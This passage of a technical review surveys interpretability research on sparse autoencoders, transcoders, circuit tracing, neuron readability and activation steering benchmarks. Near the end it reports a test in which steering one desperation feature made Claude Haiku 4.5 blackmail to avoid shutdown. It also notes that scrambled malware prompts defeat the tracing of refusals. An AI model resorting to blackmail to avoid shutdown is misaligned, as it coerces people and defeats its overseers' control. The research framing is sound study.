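where r is its random starting direction and u is any direction at right angles to r. Training can therefore give it a cosine of 0.6 with a real feature, which may be enough to be useful. A stricter limit of 0.95 reduces that 0.6 to about 0.31. Causal editing then fell from 0.73 to 0.68 and sparse probing from 0.66 to 0.64, so learned movement explains some of the performance but probably not most of it.

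### Auditing the benchmarks

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audits six evaluations from SAEBench, the standard suite for comparing SAEs. Two of them, spurious correlation removal (SCR) and targeted probe perturbation (TPP), delete SAE entries and measure the effect on classifiers. SCR starts with a classifier of professions that has learned to rely on gender, deletes the entries most associated with gender, and measures how much of the bias disappears. TPP deletes the entries that matter most for one class and checks whether probes for the other classes still work.

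Chanin trained 35 SAEs on the synthetic benchmark with 16,384 features, using five designs at seven levels of sparsity. The comparison also included three deliberately degraded SAEs and an oracle. The oracle's dictionary contained the 4,096 most common true directions, and its encoder returned their exact strengths. A sound metric should rank the oracle first and give higher scores to the trained SAEs that are closer to the true features.

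SCR ranked the oracle below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. Its scores had a rank correlation of +0.65 with true dictionary quality when it deleted 10 entries, but −0.64 when it deleted 500, so better SAEs tended to score worse at that setting. At its default setting, TPP's correlation was about zero. Sparse probing did better, with correlations between +0.49 and +0.87 on single features and combinations when it could use 16 entries. But on single features it couldn't show how much room for improvement remained, because nearly every trained SAE had an accuracy above 0.99 even though their dictionaries' average similarity to the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

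Automated interpretability and causal editing need real text, so the synthetic benchmark can't test them. Chanin therefore also made two damaged copies of a published SAE for Gemma 2 2B. One kept its encoder but had its dictionary directions shuffled among the entries. The other had random weights and a threshold set to give the usual number of active entries.

| Metric | Intact | Directions shuffled | Random weights |
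|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Sparse probing, larger set of tasks | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| TPP | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| SCR | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| Causal editing | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |

All six scores fell for random weights, though TPP is so noisy that its drop was only about one and a half times the spread between repeated runs. The first three metrics did not detect the shuffling, because they depend only on when an entry is active, not on its direction. An entry can therefore have an accurate label but a direction that belongs to something else, which matters for anyone who steers a model by adding that direction.

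Causal editing detected both damaged copies, but the soft-frozen SAEs of Korznikov and colleagues did as well on it as trained ones. These results are compatible because the encoder in a soft-frozen SAE learns to work with the directions it has, whereas shuffling breaks the connection between the encoder and the directions. Causal editing can therefore distinguish a broken SAE from a working one, but it can't show whether the working one has found the model's own features.

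Small improvements are even harder to detect. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design on Gemma, three times each, and tracked 34 scores. Only seven showed differences between the variants that were clearly not due to chance. Four of those seven measure reconstruction, which was a poor guide to recovery of the true features in the synthetic tests. SCR and TPP with 500 deletions even got worse as training went on, and Chanin recommends dropping both.

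### SAEs on untrained networks

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) left the SAE intact and randomised the model, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Some versions had the weights from before training. In others, the researchers replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, sometimes keeping the original token vectors. As a control, they fed trained models a new random vector every time a token appeared, so no token had a consistent representation.

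A language model then labelled 100 entries from each SAE and judged whether highlighted words in new texts fitted the labels. In many settings, random networks scored close to trained ones on average, while the control stayed near chance. Reconstruction scores were also often similar for random and trained networks.

The structure of text may explain much of this. If the input to a layer is a sparse combination of directions, x = Dz, then multiplying it by any matrix W gives

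Wx = (WD)z

A random layer changes the directions but not the sparse code z, so it can pass on the sparse structure of its input. In small experiments by Heap and colleagues, random layers with ReLUs seemed to make that structure sparser. An SAE then finds easily labeled entries for single words, such as "trainers" or "papers".

To test this, they measured how widely each entry's activity spread across different tokens. In trained models, the spread increased in later layers, as expected if the entries represent more abstract properties. In random networks, entries stayed concentrated on one or a few tokens. Only trained models had entries that responded to many different tokens and still fitted their labels well, a difference that the average score does not show.

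The paper, originally titled *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*, drew quick replies. In the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one commenter blamed the evaluation methods for the similar scores and offered to bet that SAE features from random networks are much worse than those from real language models. Another attributed the scores to single-word features, and gave a feature that tracks position in the text as an example of something an SAE wouldn't find in a random network. The thread also quotes a 2023 Anthropic experiment on a one-layer model with random weights, in which the researchers could interpret the single-word features but could not make much sense of the others.

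The replies are right about the features, and the token measurements support them. Heap and colleagues themselves say their result does not mean that SAEs on trained models fail to learn meaningful features. If a metric gives similar scores to a trained and a random network, a high score is weak evidence of learned computation, but the features may still be real. Heap and colleagues also cite work in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. They suggest that useful chess concepts, such as a knight fork, may not appear as sparsely in the input as words do in text.

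In the 70-million-parameter model, random networks scored lower than trained ones, but the gap narrowed in larger models. That could mean the metric becomes less informative with scale. The dictionaries also grew with model size, because by default each SAE had 64 times as many entries as its model's activations had dimensions. Heap and colleagues suspect that entries in larger dictionaries are more specific and therefore easier to label. But in the 160-million-parameter model, scores stayed stable as they raised the multiple from 16 to 128, and in the 1-billion-parameter model, SAEs with a multiple of only 2 scored similarly to the default ones. These results are evidence against dictionary size as the explanation for the narrower gap, though the checks did not include the largest model.

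## How much of a real model the methods explain

Researchers can test an explanation of a real model without a list of the model's true features. They replace part of the model with the explanation and run the modified model. If the outputs stay the same, the explanation preserves what that part contributed. If the outputs get worse, how much worse they get roughly indicates how much the explanation is missing.

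### Running a model on rebuilt activations

To test an SAE this way, a researcher replaces the activation at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction and runs the remaining layers as usual. The researcher then measures the model's loss, which is lower the better the model predicts the next token. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the usual score:

loss recovered = (L₀ − L′) / (L₀ − L)

L is the loss of the unmodified model, L′ is the loss when the reconstruction replaces the activation, and L₀ is the loss when zeros replace it. A score of 1 means the reconstruction leaves the loss unchanged, and 0 means it raises the loss as much as zeros do.

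This score is generous, because replacing the residual stream with zeros wipes out nearly everything the earlier layers computed. Suppose the untouched model has a loss of 2 and zeros raise it to 12. An SAE that raises the loss to 2.18 then scores 98.2%, the same score that *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) reported for an SAE with 16 million entries on OpenAI's GPT-4. The paper also reported, more revealingly, that with this SAE in place GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute.

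Wider dictionaries reduce the error, but perhaps not to zero. For GPT-4, Gao and colleagues fitted a formula for the unexplained share of variance, which is 1 minus the FVE:

error = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

Here n is the number of entries and k the number active at once. With 16 million entries and 128 active, the two terms are about 0.05 and 0.18. Only the first term shrinks as the dictionary grows, so by this formula more than three quarters of the error would remain in an infinitely wide SAE. This extrapolates far beyond the fitted data, but the curve did fit much better with a constant term than without one. Gao and colleagues suggest that activations may contain other kinds of structure, or unstructured noise.

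Researchers call the unexplained remainder "dark matter". Engels, Smith and Tegmark studied it in Google's Gemma 2 models and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). They fitted a linear map from each activation to the SAE's error on that activation. The map predicted between 15% and 72% of the error's variance, depending on the SAE, and about half overall. Much of what an SAE misses therefore lies in particular directions, and some of these are probably features that a wider dictionary would learn.

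The rest, which they call nonlinear error, stayed roughly constant in the middle layers as the SAEs got wider, provided the number of active entries was the same. New SAEs trained on this error alone reconstructed it poorly, and their entries were less interpretable. It also raised the model's loss in proportion to the error's size. A slower, more exact way of choosing the active entries barely reduced it, though information from SAEs at earlier layers reduced it more. Wide SAEs did badly on mostly the same tokens as narrow ones.

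Features that aren't single directions could account for some of this. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes representations of days and months that lie on circles in two-dimensional planes. Swapping the activations in those planes between prompts changes the model's answers. But correlated one-dimensional features could also produce a circle, so this interpretation is contested.

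Variance is also a poor guide to what the model uses. The same survey describes an SAE that devoted 593 entries to directions near one high-variance direction. Scrambling that direction at positions after the first token barely changed the model's output. An SAE trained to preserve both the model's outputs and its later activations gave the direction only two entries. But when SAEs are trained to preserve outputs alone, different runs find different entries, and the rebuilt activations can produce the same output through different intermediate computations.

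Recent scores on the loss test are close to perfect. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), SAEs for Gemma 2 2B recover between 98.2% and 99.7% of the loss. However, roughly 1,000 to 2,000 of their entries are active on each token, far too many to read as a short list of concepts. One design scored 99.5% with a data budget of 5 million and 99.7% with 500 million, so a hundredfold increase in training data barely changed the score. According to the paper's subtitle, functional behaviour does not guarantee reproducible features.

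As the three-direction example showed, a wrong dictionary can still rebuild activations perfectly. A proof in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows how far wrong it can be. Suppose every activation is a multiple of one direction v. Pick any direction u at right angles to v and build two dictionary entries:

d₊ = v cos θ + u sin θ
d₋ = v cos θ − u sin θ

The two dictionary entries sum to a multiple of v, so together with their negatives they rebuild every activation exactly. If θ is close to 90 degrees, both entries point almost entirely along u, which is unrelated to the data. Choosing a different u gives a different dictionary that also rebuilds every activation exactly.

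### Circuit tracing, step by step

An SAE covers one layer. Circuit tracing tries to follow the computation from prompt to output, so its errors can build up along the way. Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders on an 18-layer research model, with up to 10 million features, and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, with up to 30 million. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

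aₗ = JumpReLU(Eₗxₗ)
ŷₗ = D₁,ₗa₁ + D₂,ₗa₂ + … + Dₗ,ₗaₗ

Here xₗ is the residual stream at layer l, aₗ is the activity of that layer's features, and ŷₗ is the approximation of the MLP's output. The best transcoder for the 18-layer model had a normalised error of about 11.5%, with 88 features active per token. For Haiku the error was 21.7%, with 235 features active per token.

The hardest test replaces all the MLPs at once, so a mistake at one layer becomes part of the input to the next. The replacement model for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The researchers used only prompts where the original predicted the right token with less than 80% probability, so agreement would probably be higher on ordinary text, which has many tokens that are easy to predict.

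An approximation that is wrong half the time is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer, so the researchers correct it separately for each prompt:

1. They run the original model and record its attention patterns and the factors by which each layer rescales its input. They then hold both fixed.
2. At every layer and token, they add back the difference between the MLP's true output and the transcoder's version. These differences are the error nodes.
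3. They calculate how much each node contributes to every later one. With attention and rescaling fixed, a feature's input is a plain sum of these contributions, apart from its threshold.
4. They prune the graph. The default settings remove about nine in ten nodes and lose about 20% of the explained behaviour.
5. They sort features with related meanings into groups by hand, then test the proposed mechanism by changing those features in the original model.

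The corrected copy always matches the original model's output, so a match is no longer evidence of a good explanation. A better measure is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt rather than to error nodes, which have no inputs and no interpretation. In one example graph from the 18-layer model, that share was 61%, compared with 37% when each layer had a separate transcoder.

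Even the interpretable part may describe the copy rather than the original. To test this, Ameisen and colleagues switched off features in the original model and found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the effects on other features and the graph's predictions. When they made the same changes in both models, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies compounded over further layers. Larger dictionaries were slightly worse at predicting the direction of the effects and clearly worse at predicting their size.

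Some of the agreement with the graph is also automatic. Lindsey and colleagues point out that their procedure holds earlier layers at chosen values, so direct effects on features in those layers have to match. They treat changes in the model's output as the most important evidence, and the Dallas example does well by that standard.

Graphs that treat attention patterns as fixed leave out the most important step in some computations. For example, Haiku correctly chooses option B, 1945, in a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended. The graph traces this answer to a feature that marks B as correct, but it doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right year, because that step happens in the attention patterns.

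Error nodes can be just as damaging. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for malware in a prompt with scrambled spelling and capitals, and it refused. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so they couldn't trace where the refusal came from. This is a problem for safety work because people who want to get around a model's safeguards have reason to write unusual prompts.

Features can also be too narrow. The researchers found twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", but no single feature was active on all twelve. Features became less general as the transcoder grew, so a larger transcoder reduces the error but makes concepts harder to reassemble from their features.

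Problems like these help explain why Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying account for only about a quarter of prompts. Missing features can also make a result ambiguous. For example, they found that Haiku often selects a rhyming word before it writes the line that ends with it, but they saw features for the planned word in only about half of the poems. Either the model doesn't always plan, or the transcoder has no feature for some of the words, and the graphs can't show which explanation is right.

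Later work has made the tools more widely available and refined them. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) describes Google's Gemma Scope 2, which provides SAEs and transcoders for open Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) proposes letting the number of active features vary from layer to layer.

### Circuits that depend on the wording

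An attribution graph explains what a model does on one prompt. Most circuit research tries to explain a model's behavior on a whole task by averaging over hundreds of prompts, which assumes that the model handles them all the same way. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) tested this assumption on GPT-2 Small, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

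One of the researchers' tasks was indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should answer "Mary". They wrote variants of the task, such as one that replaced the names with "Person X" and "Person Y". For each variant, they found a circuit with the top 5% of the model's connections, then tested it on the other variants. Their faithfulness score is 1 if the circuit favours the right answer as strongly as the full model does, and 0 if it does no better than a model with every connection disrupted.

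| Model | Names circuit on names | Names circuit on letters | Letters circuit on letters | Letters circuit on names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.66 |

In all three models, the circuit found on one variant was less faithful on the other than that variant's own circuit. Adding a third person had a larger effect. On Llama, the two-person circuit scored 0.57 on three-person sentences, while the three-person circuit scored 0.98 on both kinds. But circuits found on active sentences worked about as well on passive sentences as the passive sentences' own circuit.

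Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of variants across four tasks. In 43 pairs, both circuits transferred to the other variant. Only one did in 86 pairs, and neither did in 7. In the most extreme case they describe, Qwen read a list of eight objects in eight boxes. The circuit for questions about the first box scored 0.27 on questions about the last box, while the last box's own circuit scored 0.93.

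A low score can also mean that the search for a circuit missed useful connections, rather than that the mechanisms differ. The search is unreliable, and two circuits found on separate halves of the same data share only 58% of their combined connections. The threshold for calling a transfer a failure allows for chance variation in the test prompts but not in the search. On GPT-2, the circuit found on sentences that name the giver first scored 0.85 on the full set of two-person sentences, while that set's own circuit scored only 0.73. The 7 pairs that fail in both directions are therefore better evidence of separate mechanisms than the 86 that fail in one.

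In a second experiment, which is harder to dismiss, the researchers mixed arithmetic prompts with the box questions and searched Llama for a single circuit. It scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on boxes, at least as well as the circuits found for each task alone. Those separate circuits were nearly useless on each other's task, with scores of −0.17 and 0.12. Nearly all of the mixed circuit's connections also appeared in the separate circuits. No one could have told from its high score that it was two mechanisms joined together. With a cruder search method, two of the nine mixtures didn't show this effect.

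Rai and colleagues suggest grouping prompts by the connections that matter for each prompt and finding one circuit for each group. This grouping separated the variants in all 7 pairs where neither circuit transferred. For the other pairs, it wasn't consistently better than a random split.

### The case for reading neurons directly

Researchers turned to SAEs and transcoders because individual neurons seemed unreadable. The interpretability company Goodfire argued in October and November 2026 that this was a mistake. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* proposes that the field misdiagnosed superposition and that a model's own neurons are mostly readable.

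In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in InceptionV1, an image classifier, where a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They thought the network was storing "car" across several neurons so that later layers could recover it. Cammarata now rejects this evidence. He reports that no later neuron uses that combination, and he knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

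He also ran an experiment on InceptionV1, where almost none of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. When he retrained the network with newer architectural improvements, at the same size and on the same data, 99 to 100% of the last layer's neurons became easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, and all were broadly interpretable. The smaller versions had neurons for broader concepts, such as one for cars in general where a larger network had several for particular kinds. This is evidence against the idea that a shortage of neurons forces networks to pack unrelated concepts together, which should have made the small versions the hardest to interpret.

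For language models, Cammarata gives estimates per pole, meaning the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity. In preliminary audits of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main job, 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained. He reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters but leaves the details to a later paper. In 2023, an OpenAI project he started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, using older tools on an older model.

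He thinks many neurons that seem to detect an arbitrary mixture of things started with one and came to detect related ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A researcher who saw only the finished neuron might think it detected two unrelated things.

Cammarata warns against taking the 90% figure too literally. It depends on what the auditor counts as one job rather than two, and on how many weak activations the auditor includes. For example, a neuron that responds strongly to the Titanic also responds weakly to steam engines and voyages in general.

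In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran firmer tests on a newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They first removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each pass through the model, which raised its loss by only 2.9%. The GPT-4 result is a reason not to treat even a small rise in loss as negligible, but most of a neuron's influence clearly comes from the small share of cases where it is strongly active.

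AI agents then ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote a short description of each. A separate model used the descriptions to predict which passages would activate a neuron, and was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random text. The researchers could also use a description to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This test is demanding because a description that only summarised known examples would probably fail it.

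They also disabled a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values guessed from its description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated functions, but find that the number of functions is small.

Random text is a fairly easy comparison. Suppose a neuron is strongly active in one passage in a thousand, and the 5% error rate applies to active and inactive passages alike. A search through a thousand passages would then produce about 50 false alarms and one correct match.

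Earlier results are mixed on whether neurons are the best units. In experiments by Ameisen and colleagues, transcoder features substantially outperformed neurons with their weak activations removed. But *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) describes many transcoder features as "neurons in disguise", which would mean that transcoders partly reproduce the model's own neurons.

Legible neurons would remove one of the main reasons for believing in superposition but wouldn't rule it out. The model still has far more neurons than the residual stream has dimensions, so the neurons' output directions must overlap there, even if each neuron has a clear function. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* also describes experiments on Pythia models by Gurnee and colleagues (2023), where single neurons in early layers responded to both a compound word and unrelated phrases. For one compound,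 the summed activations of three such neurons identified the word almost perfectly. That looks like the kind of distributed code Cammarata doubts, although the neurons might instead be detecting finer features that the compound combines.

### From named parts to behaviour

Even a complete list of neuron descriptions would not explain a model's complex behaviour. Researchers who built such descriptions at the AI research lab Transluce have raised this objection. In the small Boolean network from the mathematical results, for example, each of the six nodes has a simple and exact description, yet 16 different subsets of the nodes account for the output equally well.

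In a language model, the descriptions are also inexact, and their errors add up. EleutherAI, an open research group, tried to replace an SAE's encoder with a language model that read each entry's label and guessed whether the entry was active. The SAE, for Gemma 2 9B, had about 131,000 entries, of which about 50 were active on a typical token. Using the labels, the language model identified fewer than half of the active entries. It correctly classified about 90% of the inactive ones, but the remaining 10% produced around 13,000 false positives, far more than the 50 entries that were active. EleutherAI estimates that generating coherent text would require closer to 99.9% accuracy on inactive entries.

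The labels were even worse at predicting activation strength. Predicted and actual activations correlated at only about 0.1 to 0.2, and in preliminary tests, replacing the encoder completely almost destroyed the model's performance. Goodfire's descriptions come from better tools and may do better, but the 73% repair figure is for one neuron at a time. Rebuilding a whole layer from descriptions would be a much stronger test of whether they capture what the model computes.

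Even when each part of a model is described accurately, a person still has to be able to understand how the parts work together. In two-digit addition, Ameisen and colleagues found features for particular final digits and for rough ranges, several of which push the model towards the answer at once. Each feature is easy to name, but the model adds by combining many partial rules rather than by following one procedure. Arithmetic is a favourable case, because researchers know the correct answers and can test all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. They have no comparable set of cases and answers for a decision to deceive a user or abandon a task.

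### Long transcripts

There is much more to interpret when a model works as an agent, because its transcripts can run to many thousands of tokens, each with its own activations. At 235 active features per token, as in Haiku's transcoder, a 10,000-token transcript has 2.35 million feature activations. Attribution graphs scale even worse, because each graph explains only one output token and even a short prompt can produce millions of edges before pruning.

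Kevin Der, Harish Kamath and Ben Thompson tried to reduce the problem with turn-averaged SAEs, described in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026). They averaged the residual stream over all the tokens in each user or model turn of a conversation, then trained an SAE on the averages. A turn of 1,000 tokens then has one set of active features instead of 1,000.

In one example, Qwen 2.5 7B said that the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it is 95, when the correct answer is 88. The most active features of an ordinary SAE concerned digits and arithmetic. The most active turn-averaged feature concerned incorrect answers to number puzzles, which is much closer to what an auditor would want to know.

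In a broader comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.6 preferred turn-averaged features to ordinary ones as a full description of a turn 77% of the time. It picked the right turn from a set of ten 74% of the time with turn-averaged features and 95% of the time with ordinary ones, which often point to specific words. The results are preliminary, and a language model's preference doesn't show that a description is faithful.

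Averaging also weakens features that are active only briefly. If a feature is active on only one token in a turn of 500, its contribution to the average is one five-hundredth of its original strength, and the SAE may well miss it. Averaging discards the order of the tokens, so an auditor can't tell whether a feature was active before the model took an action or only afterwards. Turn-averaged features could help an auditor decide which turns to examine, but the auditor still has to look at individual tokens to work out why the model acted as it did.

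## Steering experiments

If a direction in a model's activations controls a behaviour, adding that direction should change the behaviour and leave others unchanged. Steering experiments test whether both happen. They also test interpretability, because anyone who knows what a direction does should be able to predict the effect of adding it.

### How an experiment runs

Researchers choose a direction v, a layer and a strength α. The direction can be a difference of means, a probe's weights, an entry in an SAE's dictionary, or a vector trained for the purpose. The layer is usually somewhere in the middle of the network. Researchers usually add αv to that layer's activations at every token of the prompt and the answer.

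Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, found that the added vector often has to be at least as long as the activation to visibly change the text. Two unrelated vectors in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so adding one of equal length makes the activation about √2 ≈ 1.41 times longer and turns it by about 45 degrees. Later layers rescale their input to a standard length before processing it, which reduces everything the model had already computed for that token to 1/√2, or 71%, of its normal strength. If the added vector is twice as long as the activation, this falls to 1/√5, or 45%.

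This helps explain why strong steering damages the text. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) found that raising the strength made answers less relevant to the user's instruction for every method whose strength they varied. The steered concept became steadily more prominent as they raised the strength in later layers, but in earlier layers it became more prominent and then faded.

Their scoring rule takes account of this trade-off. A language model grades each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it includes the concept (C), how relevant it is to the instruction (I) and how fluent it is (F):

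score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

The score is 0 if any of the three grades is 0, so an answer that only repeats "Golden Gate Bridge" scores 0. The possible scores are 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 and 2.

Simpler checks of coherence can miss serious damage. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) examined the common practice of flagging answers that loop or have an abnormal length. These detectors found no breakdown at some settings where the vocabulary was a third as varied as normal.

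### AxBench

Before AxBench, most tests of steering covered a few methods on a few concepts. For AxBench, Wu and colleagues took 500 concepts from the automatic labels of Google's published SAEs for Gemma 2, and steered the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions at two layers each. The supervised methods trained on 144 examples per concept, half of which expressed the concept. The researchers then gave the steered model ten everyday instructions for each concept, using five to choose the best of 14 steering strengths and the other five to score the result.

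They also measured detection, meaning how well each method recognises the concept in text. The table gives averages over both models.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (trained edits to activations) | not tested | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning, small model only | not tested | 0.676 |
| LoRA (a small set of added weights) | not tested | 0.615 |
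| ReFT-r1 (one trained direction) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE entry with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE entry chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

For prompting, the researchers had a language model write a short instruction to include the concept, then put that instruction before the user's request. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, trains one direction both to detect the concept and to steer towards it.

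Any answer that scores above zero scores at least 1, so an average of 0.165 means that at most 16.5% of the SAE-steered answers scored above zero. For difference of means, the maximum is 24%. With prompting, at least 44% of answers scored above zero. The average score for prompting also rose from about 0.71 on the smaller model to 1.07 on the larger one, while difference of means stayed at 0.24.

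The result mattered because control was one of the main advantages claimed for SAEs, which offered many labelled directions without anyone having to collect examples of each concept. AxBench took its concepts from those labelled directions and still found that a simple average over labelled examples did better. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the labels partly explain this, since automatic labelling favours individual words over more abstract concepts.

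A method that detects a concept well may not steer well. Probes were among the best methods at detecting concepts but among the worst at steering. Using labelled examples to pick SAE entries raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but didn't improve steering.

### The case for SAEs, with supervision

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench was unfair to SAEs because it relied on poor labels. They replaced the automatic labels with ones from people. Their source was Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their own posts with topics such as "baseball". They ran posts from 11 of its forums through Gemma 2 9B and followed these steps:

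1. For each SAE entry, they recorded the share of tokens in each post on which it was active.
2. They compared this with the tags and scored each pairing of an entry and a tag. The score is high if the entry is active in most posts with the tag and few others.
3. They discarded tags that appeared fewer than 50 times, along with entries that had little direct effect on the model's output.
4. They kept the 50 best pairings for each forum and chose a separate steering strength for each one.

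With labels from several forums, SAE steering scored close to LoRA, which scores about 0.6 on this model in AxBench. Prompting still scored higher than SAE steering, and its score also rose, possibly because the new labels were simpler. But when Jørgensen and Hansen looked only at the grade for including the concept, most of the gap disappeared. The new labels evidently described what the entries do much better.

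They edited the activations differently too. Instead of adding a fixed amount, they held one entry's activity at a chosen value α and kept the SAE's reconstruction error. Because the decoder is linear, this amounts to

h ← h + (α − a)d

where a is the entry's current activity and d is its direction. An entry that is already active receives a smaller push.

Better labels only partly explain the higher scores. AxBench starts with a concept and measures how well each method can steer towards it. Jørgensen and Hansen start with a whole dictionary and keep the entries that best match some tag, so concepts with no good entry are never tested. The selected entries steered better than random ones even with their old automatic labels. The researchers also tuned the selection using steering results from one layer and seven forums, although it still worked on a held-out layer and four held-out forums.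 The two studies differ less in how they chose steering strength than Jørgensen and Hansen suggest. Wu and colleagues chose a strength separately for each AxBench concept, though with fewer instructions, and did not use one strength for all features as Jørgensen and Hansen write.

An SAE can supply good steering directions if someone has labelled data to find them with. Needing labels removes much of the SAE's original advantage, because the same data could produce a steering direction through a difference of means. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering "controlled damage" and consider it more useful for checking what features do than for building products.

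Newer steering methods have narrowed the gap with prompting but not closed it. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on the same two Gemma models and added tests of knowledge, mathematics, bias, truthfulness and resistance to misuse. Some recent methods beat prompting on AxBench's own score. One of them, A-PSR, learns how strongly to steer each token. On the 2-billion-parameter model, it raised the concept grade by 1.31 points, against 0.96 for prompting, but lowered relevance to the instruction by 0.48 points, against 0.11. On either model, any activation method that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting also had larger side effects overall.

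Both benchmarks use models from 2024 with at most 9 billion parameters, so they don't show how steering compares with prompting on current systems. Prompting also can't replace steering in every case. For example, an auditor may want to suppress a model's awareness of being tested, but a prompt that mentions the test would probably make the model more aware of it.

### Why a label does not predict an effect

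Researchers usually label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most and the output tokens it directly promotes. Neither shows which later computations use the feature. *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior* (Goel, Kauvar and Turner, 2026) describes two transcoder features in an Anthropic model that both seem to mean "green". They are active on the same word in the question "What is the color of grass?", are in similar layers and promote similar tokens. Inhibiting one changes the answer from "Green" to "Red", but inhibiting the other does nothing.

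The second feature fed later features for the hexadecimal codes that web pages use for colours, so Goel and colleagues asked the model for the hex value of green. Inhibiting the second feature now changed the answer from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue).

To see whether such connections help in general, they collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, only one of which affected the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group by how likely they were to be the right one. The score is

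(rank of the right feature − 1) / (number of features − 1)

A perfect ranking scores 0, and random guessing averages 0.5. With only the texts that activate each feature most, the model scored 0.457, barely better than chance. Adding the promoted tokens improved the score to 0.446, and then adding the downstream features improved it to 0.355, still closer to chance than to a perfect ranking. Goel and colleagues chose groups of features that were hard to tell apart, so labels probably do better on typical features.

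The same ambiguity arises in safety work. In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 plays an assistant that could use blackmail to avoid being shut down, and it normally refuses. Goel and colleagues found several features related to desperation and added each in turn. Only one made the model resort to blackmail. The features downstream of that one concerned acting on desperation, while those downstream of the others concerned discussing it.

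A feature's effect can also change with steering strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen studied an SAE feature in Qwen3-1.7B for which the texts that activate it most strongly are disclaimers like those an AI might make about itself. Without steering, the model gives such a disclaimer in 87.5% of its answers to questions about its identity. Adding the feature's direction at a strength of 1,000 reduced this to zero, the opposite of what the feature's label suggests. At a strength of 500, the model answered in the voice of a contemplative philosopher, although only a minority of these answers were fully coherent. The result was cleaner in Gemma 2 2B, where subtracting a similar feature's direction made the model drop its disclaimer and speak as a collective "we", in text that passed all the study's coherence checks.

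Suppressing several entries together can have effects that suppressing each one alone does not. The researchers suppressed three Qwen entries, for philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder. Suppressing any one of them left a recipe for tomato soup intact. Suppressing all three at the same setting produced recipes with placeholders instead of content, although the entries' labels have no apparent connection to soup.

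### Directions and inputs that respond in reverse

A direction can detect a concept and still suppress it. The reason is easiest to see for a small push. The change in behaviour is then approximately

change ≈ α(g · v)

where g is the direction in which a small change to the activation would increase the behaviour fastest. Suppose v is a difference of means. Activations with the concept then have a higher average dot product with v, by exactly ‖v‖². That follows from how the researcher built v. The sign of g · v depends on what later layers do with the activation, and it can be negative.

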